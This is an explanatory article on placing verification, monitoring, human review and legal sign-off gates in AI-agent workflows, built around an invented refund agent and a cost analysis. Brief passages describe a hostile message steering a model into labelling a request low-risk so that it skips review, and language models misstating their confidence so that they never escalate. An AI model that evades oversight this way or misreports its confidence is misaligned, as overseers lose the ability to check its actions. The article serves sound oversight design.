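# Where to put formal verification, monitoring, human review and legal sign-off in AI-driven workflows

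## What is a gate, and what are the four main kinds?

A gate is a point in a workflow where a person or a program checks a decision or an action and can stop it, change it or pass it on. A workflow is the series of steps an organisation follows to complete a piece of work, such as settling an insurance claim or releasing a new version of a program. AI systems now carry out many of these steps, and in some workflows nearly all of them. Because these systems make mistakes, organisations build gates into their workflows.

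Gates are much older than AI. A bank that requires two signatures on a large cheque has one, and so does a hospital ward where a second nurse checks a dose before the first gives it. Gates have become harder to design with the arrival of AI agents, which can move money or delete a file with nobody watching. There is no agreed definition of an agent, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the usual features: an agent plans, decides and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

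The four main kinds of gate are formal verification, statistical monitoring, human review and legal sign-off. They check different things at different times, and a pass means something different at each. A single invented case can illustrate all four.

### The refund agent

An online retailer uses an AI agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a day, with an average refund of $60. For each request, the agent reads the customer's message and any photographs, looks up the order, and decides whether to pay in full, pay in part or refuse. Then it instructs the payment system and writes to the customer. If the retailer adds no gates, no employee looks at the request.

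The agent can pay a customer who has no valid claim, perhaps because it misread a delivery date, or refuse a customer who has one.

### Four kinds of gate

Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program or rule set meets its specification in every case the specification covers. The specification is an exact written statement of what the system must do. For the retailer, it might require that the refunds on an order never total more than the customer paid, and that money goes back only to the card that paid. Engineers write these requirements in a formal language, and a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, confirms that the payment code meets them whatever the agent requests. They do this before the code goes live and again whenever they change it.

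The proof covers the ordinary code that carries out payments, but not the agent's judgement. A pass means the code matches the specification. If a customer lies about a broken lamp and the agent believes her, the $60 refund still satisfies both lines of the specification.

IMDA advises organisations to build limits into the system rather than write them into the agent's instructions, especially for riskier actions. For example, an organisation can block a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. One of IMDA's cases is Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose payroll agent works under a ceiling on the month's bank transfer. The company sets the ceiling before each run, and hardware blocks any action outside the limits before it happens. A limit like this is a useful gate, but it becomes formal verification only when someone proves that no sequence of requests can get around it.

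Statistical monitoring checks a stream of decisions, usually after they take effect, for signs that the error rate has changed. The retailer might track the share of requests that the agent approves, the average payment and the number of complaints each hour. If approvals jump from 70 to 85 percent the morning after a software update, the monitor alerts an employee who can pause the agent. This stretches the word "gate" a little, because the refunds that set off the alarm have already gone out and pausing the agent can only stop later ones.

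In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe the aim of this monitoring as distinguishing an agent that still behaves as it did when the organisation approved it from one that has drifted. They want the monitoring to run independently of the agent, without relying on the agent's own reports. Because the monitor detects changes in behaviour, it can miss errors that the agent has made at a steady rate since its first day. To detect those errors, the retailer also needs an audit sample, a random share of decisions that people check in full, however confident the system was.

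In human review, a person examines a single decision and its evidence. For example, every refund above $500 might wait for an employee, who reads the message, looks at the photographs and the order, and then approves, changes or rejects the agent's proposal. Smaller refunds can also reach the employee through escalation, in which an automated system sends a decision to a person. The agent might escalate when a photograph shows a different product from the one on the order. Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, a vendor's guide to its own work-tracking software, recommends that companies define these triggers themselves (missing information, a change above a set size, a policy boundary) rather than rely on the agent to judge its own confidence.

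Approval here means that one person thought the decision was right, given the evidence on the screen and the time available. Its reliability depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it, and on approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a reviewer handles more approvals.

Legal sign-off is approval by a named person, who takes on a legal or professional duty by giving it. It is used to establish whether the organisation may do something at all and who is responsible for it. For example, if a customer writes that a kettle burned her hand and asks for a refund, a careless reply could admit liability for the injury, so the agent stops and a company lawyer has to sign the reply. The retailer might also require its finance director to sign the refund policy before the agent first applies it.

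Software companies use "sign-off" more loosely. Atlassian uses it for any approval before a high-risk action, and its product records who decided and when. That record is useful, but the person named is answerable only if a law, a profession's rules or a contract makes them so. A signature also doesn't show that anyone examined the facts carefully. Human review and legal sign-off can coincide, as when a radiologist checks an AI system's reading of a scan and then signs the report.

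### Blocking gates and the point of no return

Work waits at a blocking gate until the check is finished, but continues at a non-blocking gate while the check runs alongside or afterwards. The proof blocks a release of code, and the review above $500 and the lawyer's signature each block a single case. Monitoring is normally non-blocking.

Risk managers made this distinction before AI agents existed. The University of Exeter's *Risk and control types* separates preventative controls, which provide a hard stop, from detective controls, which identify a breach or a growing risk. It adds that detective controls need corrective ones to follow them up. For example, an alarm at the retailer is useless unless the employee who receives it has the authority to pause the agent.

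Writers on agents tend to sort actions by how much harm they can do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requires no gate for searches and other safe, reversible actions. Recoverable actions get a "soft gate", where the agent acts and notifies a user who can undo the result. Deleting data or sending money gets a "hard gate", where the agent must wait. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses similar levels, the highest of which requires fresh approval for payments and deletions.

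The *Hitchhiker's Guide* classifies sending an email as recoverable, while IMDA lists sending communications as irreversible, alongside making payments. IMDA's classification seems right for the refund agent, because once a customer has read that her $60 is on its way, the retailer has made a promise that a second email does not undo.

The disagreement is about which step is the point of no return, after which the organisation cannot undo an action without unacceptable expense or disruption. Software engineers have long faced this problem in workflows that span several systems, where a failure at step five may mean reversing steps one to four. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a design guide for such workflows, tells engineers to identify which steps they can reverse and to put the irreversible ones after all critical checks have succeeded. In its guide to a related design,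 the saga, Microsoft calls the point of no return the "pivot transaction".

For a mistaken refund, the pivot is the payment. The retailer could ask for its $60 back, but the staff time would cost more than that. The retailer can still correct a mistaken refusal a week later by paying. A check that runs the next morning is therefore too late for a mistaken refund but soon enough for a mistaken refusal. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the exchange as "notification rather than control" if an agent has already done something irreversible before it asks.

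### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on oversight often use the word "loop" instead of "gate". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to three fields that each gave the person a different job. In aviation the person prevents unintended harm, in autonomous weapons the person authorises consequential acts, and in machine learning the person's responses are used for further training.

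The clearest definitions of human involvement come from the weapons debate. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons can do so under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and human-out-of-the-loop weapons can do so without human input or interaction. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), an article on the US Department of Defense, uses "off the loop" for the last category.

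In a refund workflow, a person is in the loop when an employee must approve a payment before it goes out. A person is on the loop when the agent pays by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it. People are out of the loop when nobody watches live, although Atlassian still allows for audits and spot checks afterwards, which makes its version milder than the military one. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI also include "human-in-command", meaning that people decide whether and when to use the system at all.

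These phrases are useful but coarse. The refund agent has a person in the loop for a $900 television and perhaps nobody for a $20 cable at three in the morning. The phrases also describe supervision as planned, which may not match what happens in practice. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because their supervision was so limited, and the same doubt applies to a lone supervisor watching seven refunds a minute, day and night. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists more positions: a person may approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream, step in during the work, inspect the result or investigate an incident. Each involves different information, delay and workload.

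### Counting what a gate catches

Three terms describe how well a gate performs. The base rate of error is the share of decisions that are wrong when they reach the gate. The catch rate is the share of those errors that the gate stops. A false alarm is a correct decision that the gate stops or sends for review.

Suppose that 2 percent of the refund agent's decisions, or 200 a day, are wrong. A gate just before payment stops 80 percent of the wrong decisions and 5 percent of the correct ones.

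| | Gate stops | Gate passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct decisions | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

This is a decent gate, but three out of four decisions it stops are correct. At a base rate of 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, even a small share of the correct ones outnumbers the errors. If the agent improves until only 0.5 percent of its decisions are wrong, the same gate stops 40 errors and about 498 correct decisions, so only about one in thirteen stopped decisions is an error. A second gate behind the first has the same problem even if the agent doesn't improve, because only 40 of the 9,350 decisions that reach it, or 0.4 percent, are wrong.

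In practice the retailer does not see this table. It can count the 650 cases the gate stopped and work out which were errors. The 40 errors the gate missed look like all the other approved refunds until a customer complains or an audit happens to sample one.

### Why the choice has become pressing

Agents are spreading fastest in large organisations. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), an annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 percent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier.

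The agents also work for longer at a stretch. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, cite a 25-hour run by OpenAI's coding agent Codex and other coding work that lasted days. Longer runs matter because errors accumulate. If the refund agent has a 99.3 percent chance of getting each of the three steps to its decision right, and any mistake makes the result wrong, about 2 percent of its decisions will be wrong. With the same accuracy per step, a 50-step task goes wrong about 30 percent of the time. These estimates are somewhat high because agents notice and repair some of their own mistakes, but longer tasks still go wrong more often.

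Bengio and colleagues say that as action chains grow longer and more complex, people cannot approve each action, and Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. Automated checks alone are not an obvious substitute, and companies seem to be wavering about relying on them. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56 percent of organisations deploying autonomous agents in an August survey let some changes to live systems through on automated results alone or were building towards that within a year. The July figure was 75 percent, though such a steep fall in one month may partly reflect who answered the survey.

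At three minutes a case, reviewing the retailer's 10,000 refunds takes 500 hours, or a full eight-hour day for about 63 people working without a break. A team of ten could review only 1,600 in that day, so someone has to decide which ones.

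## How do organisations decide which decisions get which gate?

Organisations usually sort actions into risk tiers by how much harm they could cause, and attach a gate to each tier. A typical scheme, like the one in the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, has three tiers. In the lowest, the agent acts freely; in the middle, it acts and notifies someone who can undo the result; and in the highest, it waits for approval.

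IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company in Singapore, set tiers of human oversight for the agent that handles its internal IT requests. Before launch, the company scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lightest tier, where the agent proposes a fix and the employee who asked for help confirms it. No engineer checks these requests in real time, but a reviewer regularly audits a cross-section. For another 30 percent, such as failed connections between systems, the agent writes up a diagnosis and a proposed fix, and a qualified engineer must approve it before anything runs. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which includes security changes and releases to live systems.

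Dayos is stricter than the typical scheme because its middle tier requires approval before the agent acts and its top tier excludes the agent. The case study reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rate for any tier, so it is hard to tell whether the company assigned decisions to the right tiers.

Some companies grade whole agents instead of individual actions. MSD, a pharmaceutical company and another of IMDA's cases, assigns each agent to one of five levels of agency, based on what the agent may do, which data it can reach and how closely people oversee it. Lower-level agents go through a light approval process, while higher-level ones go through technical review and testing. This takes much less work than grading every action, but it would be too coarse for the refund agent, which can send $20 or $900 with the same permissions.

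### Deny, allow and ask rules

Software needs explicit rules to act on a tier. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that puts every proposed action through three stages. Deny rules first block dangerous actions unconditionally. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through without interrupting anyone. Any remaining actions go to a person.

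The order of the rules matters because an action can match more than one. A $40 refund to a stranger's card is small enough to match the retailer's allow rule, but the retailer wants to block it, so the deny rule has to run first.

The same order can also let a case skip a review it needs. Say the customer who burned her hand wants $45 back for the kettle. If the allow rule checks only the amount, the agent pays her and sends an apology, and the case never reaches the person who would have passed it to the lawyer. The retailer has to write the exception into the allow rule itself, so that it covers refunds up to $500 unless the message mentions an injury.

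Tencent, the Chinese technology company, builds such an exception into its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them or run commands. A developer can approve a command once for a whole project, but CodeBuddy can require approval again if a similar command looks suspicious. In IMDA's example, the developer has approved a command that fetches a documentation page, and a later version also writes an unexpected file.

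The Amazon Web Services guidance page *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* allows these standing approvals for routine work if each one applies to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and if the organisation can audit and revoke it. It advises against approving every future operation of a given type, because that removes human oversight from the whole type.

Sources disagree somewhat about how to handle actions that nobody foresaw. Huang and Zhou send them to a person. IMDA suggests denying them by default if no approval policy exists or the supervisor is unreachable. AWS also generally recommends blocking actions when no reviewer answers in time. For refunds, blocking seems the better default, since a customer who waits until morning for $60 loses very little.

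### Seven questions for sorting a decision

Dayos used three questions, and IMDA lists about ten risk factors, including access to sensitive data and task complexity. Seven questions cover most of the same points, and their answers suggest different gates.

If someone can state the correct outcome exactly, a fixed rule can check it at any volume, and an engineer may be able to prove that the rule always holds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends giving each check to the least complex mechanism capable of it, which is a good reason to ask early whether a fixed rule would be enough, before paying a person to do something as simple as comparing two numbers.

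Whether a decision should wait for a check depends largely on whether anyone can undo the resulting action and how much harm it would do if it were wrong. The number of such decisions then determines whether people could review them all.

The choice of gate depends partly on how soon the organisation can find out whether a decision was right. Monitoring complaints works only if wrong decisions produce complaints. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts software, where errors surface quickly and a program can check the output, with law, where checking takes a qualified practitioner.

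One criterion is whether the decision needs judgement. X0PA, a recruitment software company among IMDA's cases, lets AI agents score and rank applicants but leaves shortlisting and final selection to people. It trains these people to expect that an agent may misread an unusual career path.

Finally, does a law or another binding rule name a person who must decide? If so, that overrides the other six answers, so asking this question first saves time.

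The table applies the questions to five of the retailer's decisions. It assumes that the agent approves 70 percent of requests, or 7,000 a day, and that 100 of those are for more than $500.

| | Keeping refunds within the price paid and on the original card | Paying $60 for a broken lamp | Refusing a $60 claim | Paying $900 for a television | Replying about a burn from a kettle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
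| Exact correct outcome? | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Can the retailer undo it? | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Harm if wrong | Large, as a fault could repeat on every payment | $60 | $60 and perhaps a customer | $900 | Possibly a lawsuit |
| How many? | 7,000 a day | About 6,900 a day | 3,000 a day | 100 a day | A few a month |
| When does the truth come out? | At once | Often never | Within days, if the customer complains | Often never | After months |
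| Needs judgement? | No | Some | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Does a binding rule name a person? | No | No | No | No | Yes, a company lawyer |
| Gate | Formal verification | Monitoring and an audit sample | Appeal to a person and an audit sample | Human review before payment | Legal sign-off |

The lamp payment is hard to assign to a gate because it is small but irreversible. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, and AWS puts financial transactions in its strictest tier. A retailer that followed either list literally would review all 7,000 payments a day, which would take 350 hours at three minutes each. Here, the small sum and the large number of payments have to outweigh irreversibility. IMDA's framework allows for this elsewhere, describing an arrangement where an agent needs approval only for critical steps, such as payments above a set amount.

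A refusal involves the same $60, but the retailer can reverse it, and the customer has good reason to complain. Customers rarely report receiving money they weren't owed. Some customers who are refused give up without complaining, so the retailer still needs to audit a sample of refusals.

None of the five uses the middle tier, where the system notifies a person who can cancel. The retailer could add one for refunds between $200 and $500 by alerting a supervisor and holding each payment for two hours so that the supervisor can cancel it. The hold achieves nothing if the supervisor ignores the alerts.

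### How the published guidance differs

AWS's baseline lets agents read data freely, requires a single reviewer for low-risk changes, and sets stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. AWS warns against sending every action to a reviewer, which leads to rubber-stamping, and against showing reviewers a proposed action without its reasoning, supporting data and likely consequences. It also warns that work stalls indefinitely if there is no time limit or substitute when a reviewer doesn't answer.

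IMDA would also put checkpoints at high-stakes and irreversible actions, and at unusual behaviour, such as an agent choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It is more cautious than AWS about letting agents read data, because it counts access to sensitive data as a risk in itself. That caution suits the refund agent. If the agent opens the wrong customer's order and quotes that customer's address in a reply, it has caused a data breach without changing any records. The AWS baseline would in principle cover the reply as a message to an outsider, but the retailer sends 10,000 replies a day, too many for people to read before they go out.

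Reid and colleagues, in a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department in August 2026, pay more attention to how much work reviewers can handle. They want organisations to set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, in each risk tier, over a given period. Above that limit, the organisation must slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers. AWS also advises adjusting the tiers if reviewers show signs of fatigue, but by then some careless approvals have already gone through.

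Reviewing the retailer's 100 large refunds takes five hours a day. If the number triples in December, review will take 15 hours, and a single reviewer with no limit on her workload will probably start approving refunds faster. With a limit, customers wait longer for their money, but managers can at least see the delay.

The documents also differ on how to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. IMDA recommends tracking how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond, since few overrides and fast responses may mean rubber-stamping. They may also mean the agent is usually right. Reid and colleagues track these figures too, but add a more direct test, in which the organisation puts decisions it knows are wrong into the queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. They also suggest reserving a share of decisions for people to make themselves, so that reviewers keep their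 skills.

Deciding who or what should assign the tier is harder. Reid and colleagues send low-confidence actions to a person, but note that language models frequently misstate their confidence. AWS doesn't let a language model make the final risk decision if the model reads the same untrusted material as the request, because a hostile message could cause it to label the request low-risk. Fixed rules should assign the tier. A model's suggestion can be an optional input, but the rules should recheck it.

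Fixed rules work well for checking amounts and card numbers, but less well for recognising injuries. A customer burned by a kettle may write that her palm "came up in blisters" without using any word on the retailer's list of injury terms, and a language model is much more likely to understand her. One compromise is to let the model move a case into a stricter tier but never into a lighter one. A hostile message could then waste a reviewer's time, but it couldn't use the model to bypass the review of a payment.

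### How Meta re-sorted its product reviews

In 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed its review tiers for deciding whether a new product feature is safe to launch. Until then, human assessors had to approve updates before they reached billions of users. Using internal documents, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* that the company would soon automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team then checks its own compliance with those requirements. Manual review is still available, for example for projects with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to ask for it.

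Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, still using human expertise for novel and complex issues, and auditing the automated decisions. The "low-risk" label seems doubtful, since internal documents show that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Changes in these areas can still be trivial, and the reporting doesn't establish how many of the automated reviews involved trivial changes.

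Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, objected to the coverage in an interview in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said people write down in advance the decisions that need no nuanced discussion, such as rules for deleting data, and software applies them. Anything the automated review flags or doesn't cover goes to a person, he said.

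Sherman's account and the leaked documents are compatible. If people write the rules and software applies them, much depends on how the product team describes its feature in the questionnaire. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, from the campaign group EPIC, makes the related objection that assessing a product takes expertise from several disciplines and an understanding of who will use it and whom it will affect.

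In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation on the grounds that technology could handle routine processes (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). It cut more than 100 jobs, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*.

The following March, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product gave the company's fullest account of the new system. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) writes that Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year and wants manual processes to be "the fallback". In most cases AI makes a first pass, while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on novel and high-impact cases. That sounds like more human checking than the 2025 documents described. But Protti gives no figures for how often the experts overrule the first pass or what the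 audits have found, so outsiders cannot tell whether the right cases are getting lighter review.

### Where sorting goes wrong

Each action is assigned a tier on its own, but harm can build up across actions that each look harmless. Suppose a fraud ring opens 200 accounts and claims one $60 refund a day on each. Every claim falls in the lightest tier, and the ring collects $12,000 a day. Huang and Zhou describe such actions as "individually safe but collectively dangerous" and recommend outer limits, including caps on budgets and on how often an agent can act. Harm can also build up without fraud. Reid and colleagues point out that it sometimes emerges from many individually reasonable actions by several agents, with no decisive step that anyone could have stopped.

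The retailer can limit the total it refunds to each customer without review. It can also follow AWS and let request frequency and recent anomalies affect the tier, so that the tenth claim from one address faces a stricter gate than the first. However, a limit per customer misses a ring with 200 accounts. A cap on the day's total may miss it too, because the ring's $12,000 is less than 3 percent of the $420,000 that the retailer pays out daily.

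The labels are open to dispute. One guide classes an email as recoverable, while another classes it as irreversible. Dayos puts access requests in its lightest tier and permission changes in its heaviest, yet granting access often means changing a permission. The company also treats everything in the lightest tier as fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw mistaken access in a minute, but this doesn't remove any copies of files the employee made in the meantime.

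Finer categories would settle some of these disputes, but Huang and Zhou warn that very fine ones make the classifier hard to maintain, while coarse ones block safe actions. A simpler remedy is to write a few worked examples for each tier and put doubtful types of action in the stricter tier until an audit shows they can safely move down.

Staff can also describe their work so that it falls into a lighter tier, which is the worry about Meta's questionnaires. At the retailer, an employee with a target for closed cases could enter the $900 television as two part-refunds of $450, both under the $500 limit. The best defence is to take the facts from records instead of from the person seeking approval. A rule that adds up all the refunds on an order would catch the split.

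Records help less when the decision depends on a prediction, such as how a new feature might affect teenagers. Somebody has to read the proposal, and that person's bonus shouldn't depend on the launch date. Meta's reply, that it audits the automated decisions, is the right kind of answer if the auditors are independent and can change the sorting. Jarmak warns that an action can still run after an advisory review has recorded a rejection. For the retailer, auditing 1 percent of its 6,900 smaller payments means 69 cases a day, or about three and a half hours of work. If the auditor finds that a third of the broken-lamp claims are false, she needs the authority to move lamps into a stricter tier, or the agent will keep paying the false claims.

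## When is a gate worth its cost?

Sorting decisions into tiers puts the strictest gates where a mistake would do the most harm, but even a well-placed gate can cost more than it saves. A short calculation with six numbers shows whether a gate is worth its cost.

Suppose the retailer is considering human review for refunds between $300 and $500, which the agent now pays on its own. The agent handles about 200 of these a day and gets 0.5 percent of them wrong, and each wrong payment costs the retailer $400 on average. A reviewer who costs $30 an hour spends three minutes on each refund, so a check costs $1.50. She catches 90 percent of the wrong payments. She also stops 2 percent of the correct ones, and each false alarm costs $5 in extra work and apologies.

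### The cost formula

Over seven weeks the reviewer sees about 10,000 of these refunds, of which 50 are wrong. She catches 45 of the wrong ones, which saves the retailer $18,000, or $1.80 per refund reviewed. Her time costs $15,000. She also stops 199 of the 9,950 correct refunds, which costs another $995. The gate therefore costs $15,995 in total, or about $1.60 per refund reviewed.

Written out in general, a gate pays when

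base rate of error × catch rate × loss per error > cost per check + share of correct decisions × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm.

The loss per error should include only what the gate would prevent. If the retailer usually recovers $100 of a mistaken refund anyway, the loss is $300, the saving falls to $1.35, and the gate is no longer worth its cost.

The 20-cent margin is thin and depends heavily on how many errors the reviewer catches. If she catches 13.6 percent, a rate researchers have measured for human review, the saving drops to $0.27 per refund while the cost stays at $1.60, so the gate loses $1.33 on every refund it checks. At these costs, she has to catch about 80 percent of the errors to break even.

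Small payments have the same problem even with a good reviewer. For a $60 lamp, a 90 percent catch rate also saves only $0.27, or $1.08 if the agent made four times as many mistakes. That supports using only monitoring and an audit sample for lamps. But a weak check can be worthwhile if it is cheap. A program that caught 13.6 percent of the $400 errors for one cent a check, with the same false alarms, would save 27 cents for every 11 cents it cost.

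### Deming's all-or-none rule

Manufacturers faced this choice long before AI, when they had to decide whether to inspect the parts they bought. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains a rule for this from *Out of the Crisis*, a book by the statistician W. Edwards Deming. Let p be the average share of defective parts, k1 the cost of inspecting one part, and k2 the cost of repairing a finished product with a bad part in it. Skipping an inspection costs p × k2 on average, so the manufacturer should inspect every part if p is above k1/k2, and none if p is below it. The cost of replacing a bad part doesn't affect the decision because the manufacturer pays it either way.

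Inspecting half the parts is never the cheapest choice under this rule. The parts all look alike before inspection, so if inspecting one saves money on average, inspecting each of the others does too.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every incoming circuit at $0.30 each. A bad circuit cost $30 to repair later, so testing would break even if 1 percent of circuits were bad, but only 0.015 percent were. The testing wasted nearly 30 cents a circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 circuits. A department store, by contrast, should have checked every transaction. Each check cost $0.25, correcting a mistake later cost $500, and one transaction in 1,000 was wrong, which was twice the break-even rate.

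Deming's rule is the cost formula for an inspector who catches every error and raises no false alarms. For the $400 refunds, the break-even error rate under this rule is 0.375 percent. It rises to 0.44 percent with a reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors and raises some false alarms, and to 2.9 percent with one who catches 13.6 percent, which is nearly six times the agent's actual error rate.

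The rule assumes that the manufacturer is dealing with only one part, that it tests the final product before passing it on, that the product fails this test if and only if the part is bad, and that spare parts are available. The supplier's process must also be in statistical control, with a defect rate that varies only by chance around a steady average. SPC for Excel adds that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough parts to confirm that the process is in control.

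Refunds fit these assumptions badly. No final test catches a wrongly paid refund the way one catches a television with a bad circuit, so the mistake may never be found. The agent's error rate can also jump when the supplier updates the underlying model or a fraud ring finds a new method. If the retailer applied Deming's rule to last month's error rate, it could remove a gate just before errors rose enough to justify keeping it.

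Deming hoped that manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything. Papadakis, a supervisor of inspection technology in manufacturing, used several factory cases to test Deming's rule for when to inspect everything. Full inspection had saved money where the rule called for it, but in several cases the process never improved enough for the manufacturer to stop inspecting everything.

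### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Unlike Deming's parts, which look alike before inspection, an AI system's decisions often come with some indication of which are doubtful. In papers published in 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out how a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, should use such an indication. Recent work such as *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) still cites both papers.

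Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0, and abstaining has a loss of c. A classifier that is 85 percent sure of its best answer will lose 0.15 on average by giving it, so it should answer if c is 0.2. In general, it should abstain when its confidence is at or below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision doesn't depend on how far confidence exceeds this threshold. If c is 0.2, the classifier should answer whether it is 88 or 96 percent sure.

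*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) includes a version of the rule in which the cost of abstaining can vary from case to case. This suits refunds, where a $1.50 check is a larger fraction of a small loss. The agent should send a $400 refund to a person unless it is more than 99.6 percent sure, but for a $60 refund 97.5 percent is enough. To get these thresholds, the retailer divides the cost of a check by the loss, as Deming did, but now compares the result with the risk of each refund instead of the average risk.

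All this depends on knowing the probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that they are usually unknown in practice, and that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are far from the true values. Language models often misstate their confidence. An agent that reports 99 percent confidence in every $60 refund but is right only 95 percent of the time will never ask for help, even though its true accuracy is low enough that it should ask every time.

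Chow's rule also assumes that abstaining has a fixed cost, regardless of how accurate the reviewer is. Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure about a claim with a possibly doctored photograph, and wrongly paying or wrongly refusing costs $60. Deciding on its own then costs $6 on average, so under Chow's rule the agent would hand the case to a reviewer whose time costs $1.50. But if she is right only 88 percent of the time on doctored photographs, handing it over costs $8.70 on average, $7.20 in mistakes plus $1.50 for her time.

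Learning to defer is a family of methods that take the person's errors into account. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel described the idea under that name in 2018. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) describes a second model that decides whether the person or the AI should judge each case. According to *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025), early versions estimated the confidence of the classifier and the expert, and deferred when the expert was more confident. Others trained the classifier to be strong where the expert was weak, often training it jointly with the mechanism that chose between them.

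These methods need many recorded decisions from the expert, which *PLACO* (2026) lists as a drawback. About one of the retailer's 200 daily refunds is a wrong payment, which averages roughly 18 a year for each of 20 kinds of product. That is too few to learn much about where the reviewer goes wrong. Most of this research also assumes that the expert stays the same between training and use, which is doubtful for a reviewer on her two-hundredth case of the day.

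### What a second gate adds

An organisation that wants to catch more than 80 percent of errors may add a second check after the first. The first check misses 20 of every 100 errors. If the second also catches 80 percent and its misses are independent of the first's, it catches 16 of those 20, bringing the total to 96 percent. If it misses exactly the same errors as the first, the total stays at 80 percent.

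Most pairs of checks fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake. It adds the overlap expected by chance to an extra amount that depends on the correlation between their errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the closest possible match for checkers of equal accuracy. For two checks that each miss 20 percent, the formula becomes

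share of errors both miss = 4% + 16% × correlation.

At a correlation of 0.39, they both miss about 10 percent, so together they catch about 90. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured that correlation on language tasks, so it is only a rough guide to refunds.

The cost formula also applies to the second gate, but only the additional errors it catches count. On the $400 refunds, a second check would save $0.32 per refund if the two checks' errors were independent, about $0.20 if their correlation were 0.39, and $0.06 if it were 0.8. None of these savings justifies another human reviewer at $1.60. An AI check that costs $0.12, including false alarms, would save more than it costs in the first two cases but lose money in the third.

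### Why checkers share errors

Two AI models can make the same mistake because they have similar training data or designs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model judged another, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have made the same mistake.

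Adding more models to a vote helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli had nine models from seven families vote on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by a standard statistical formula the nine votes carried as much information as about 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with a divided human majority, but models also share errors on questions whose answers are less a matter of opinion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87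 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

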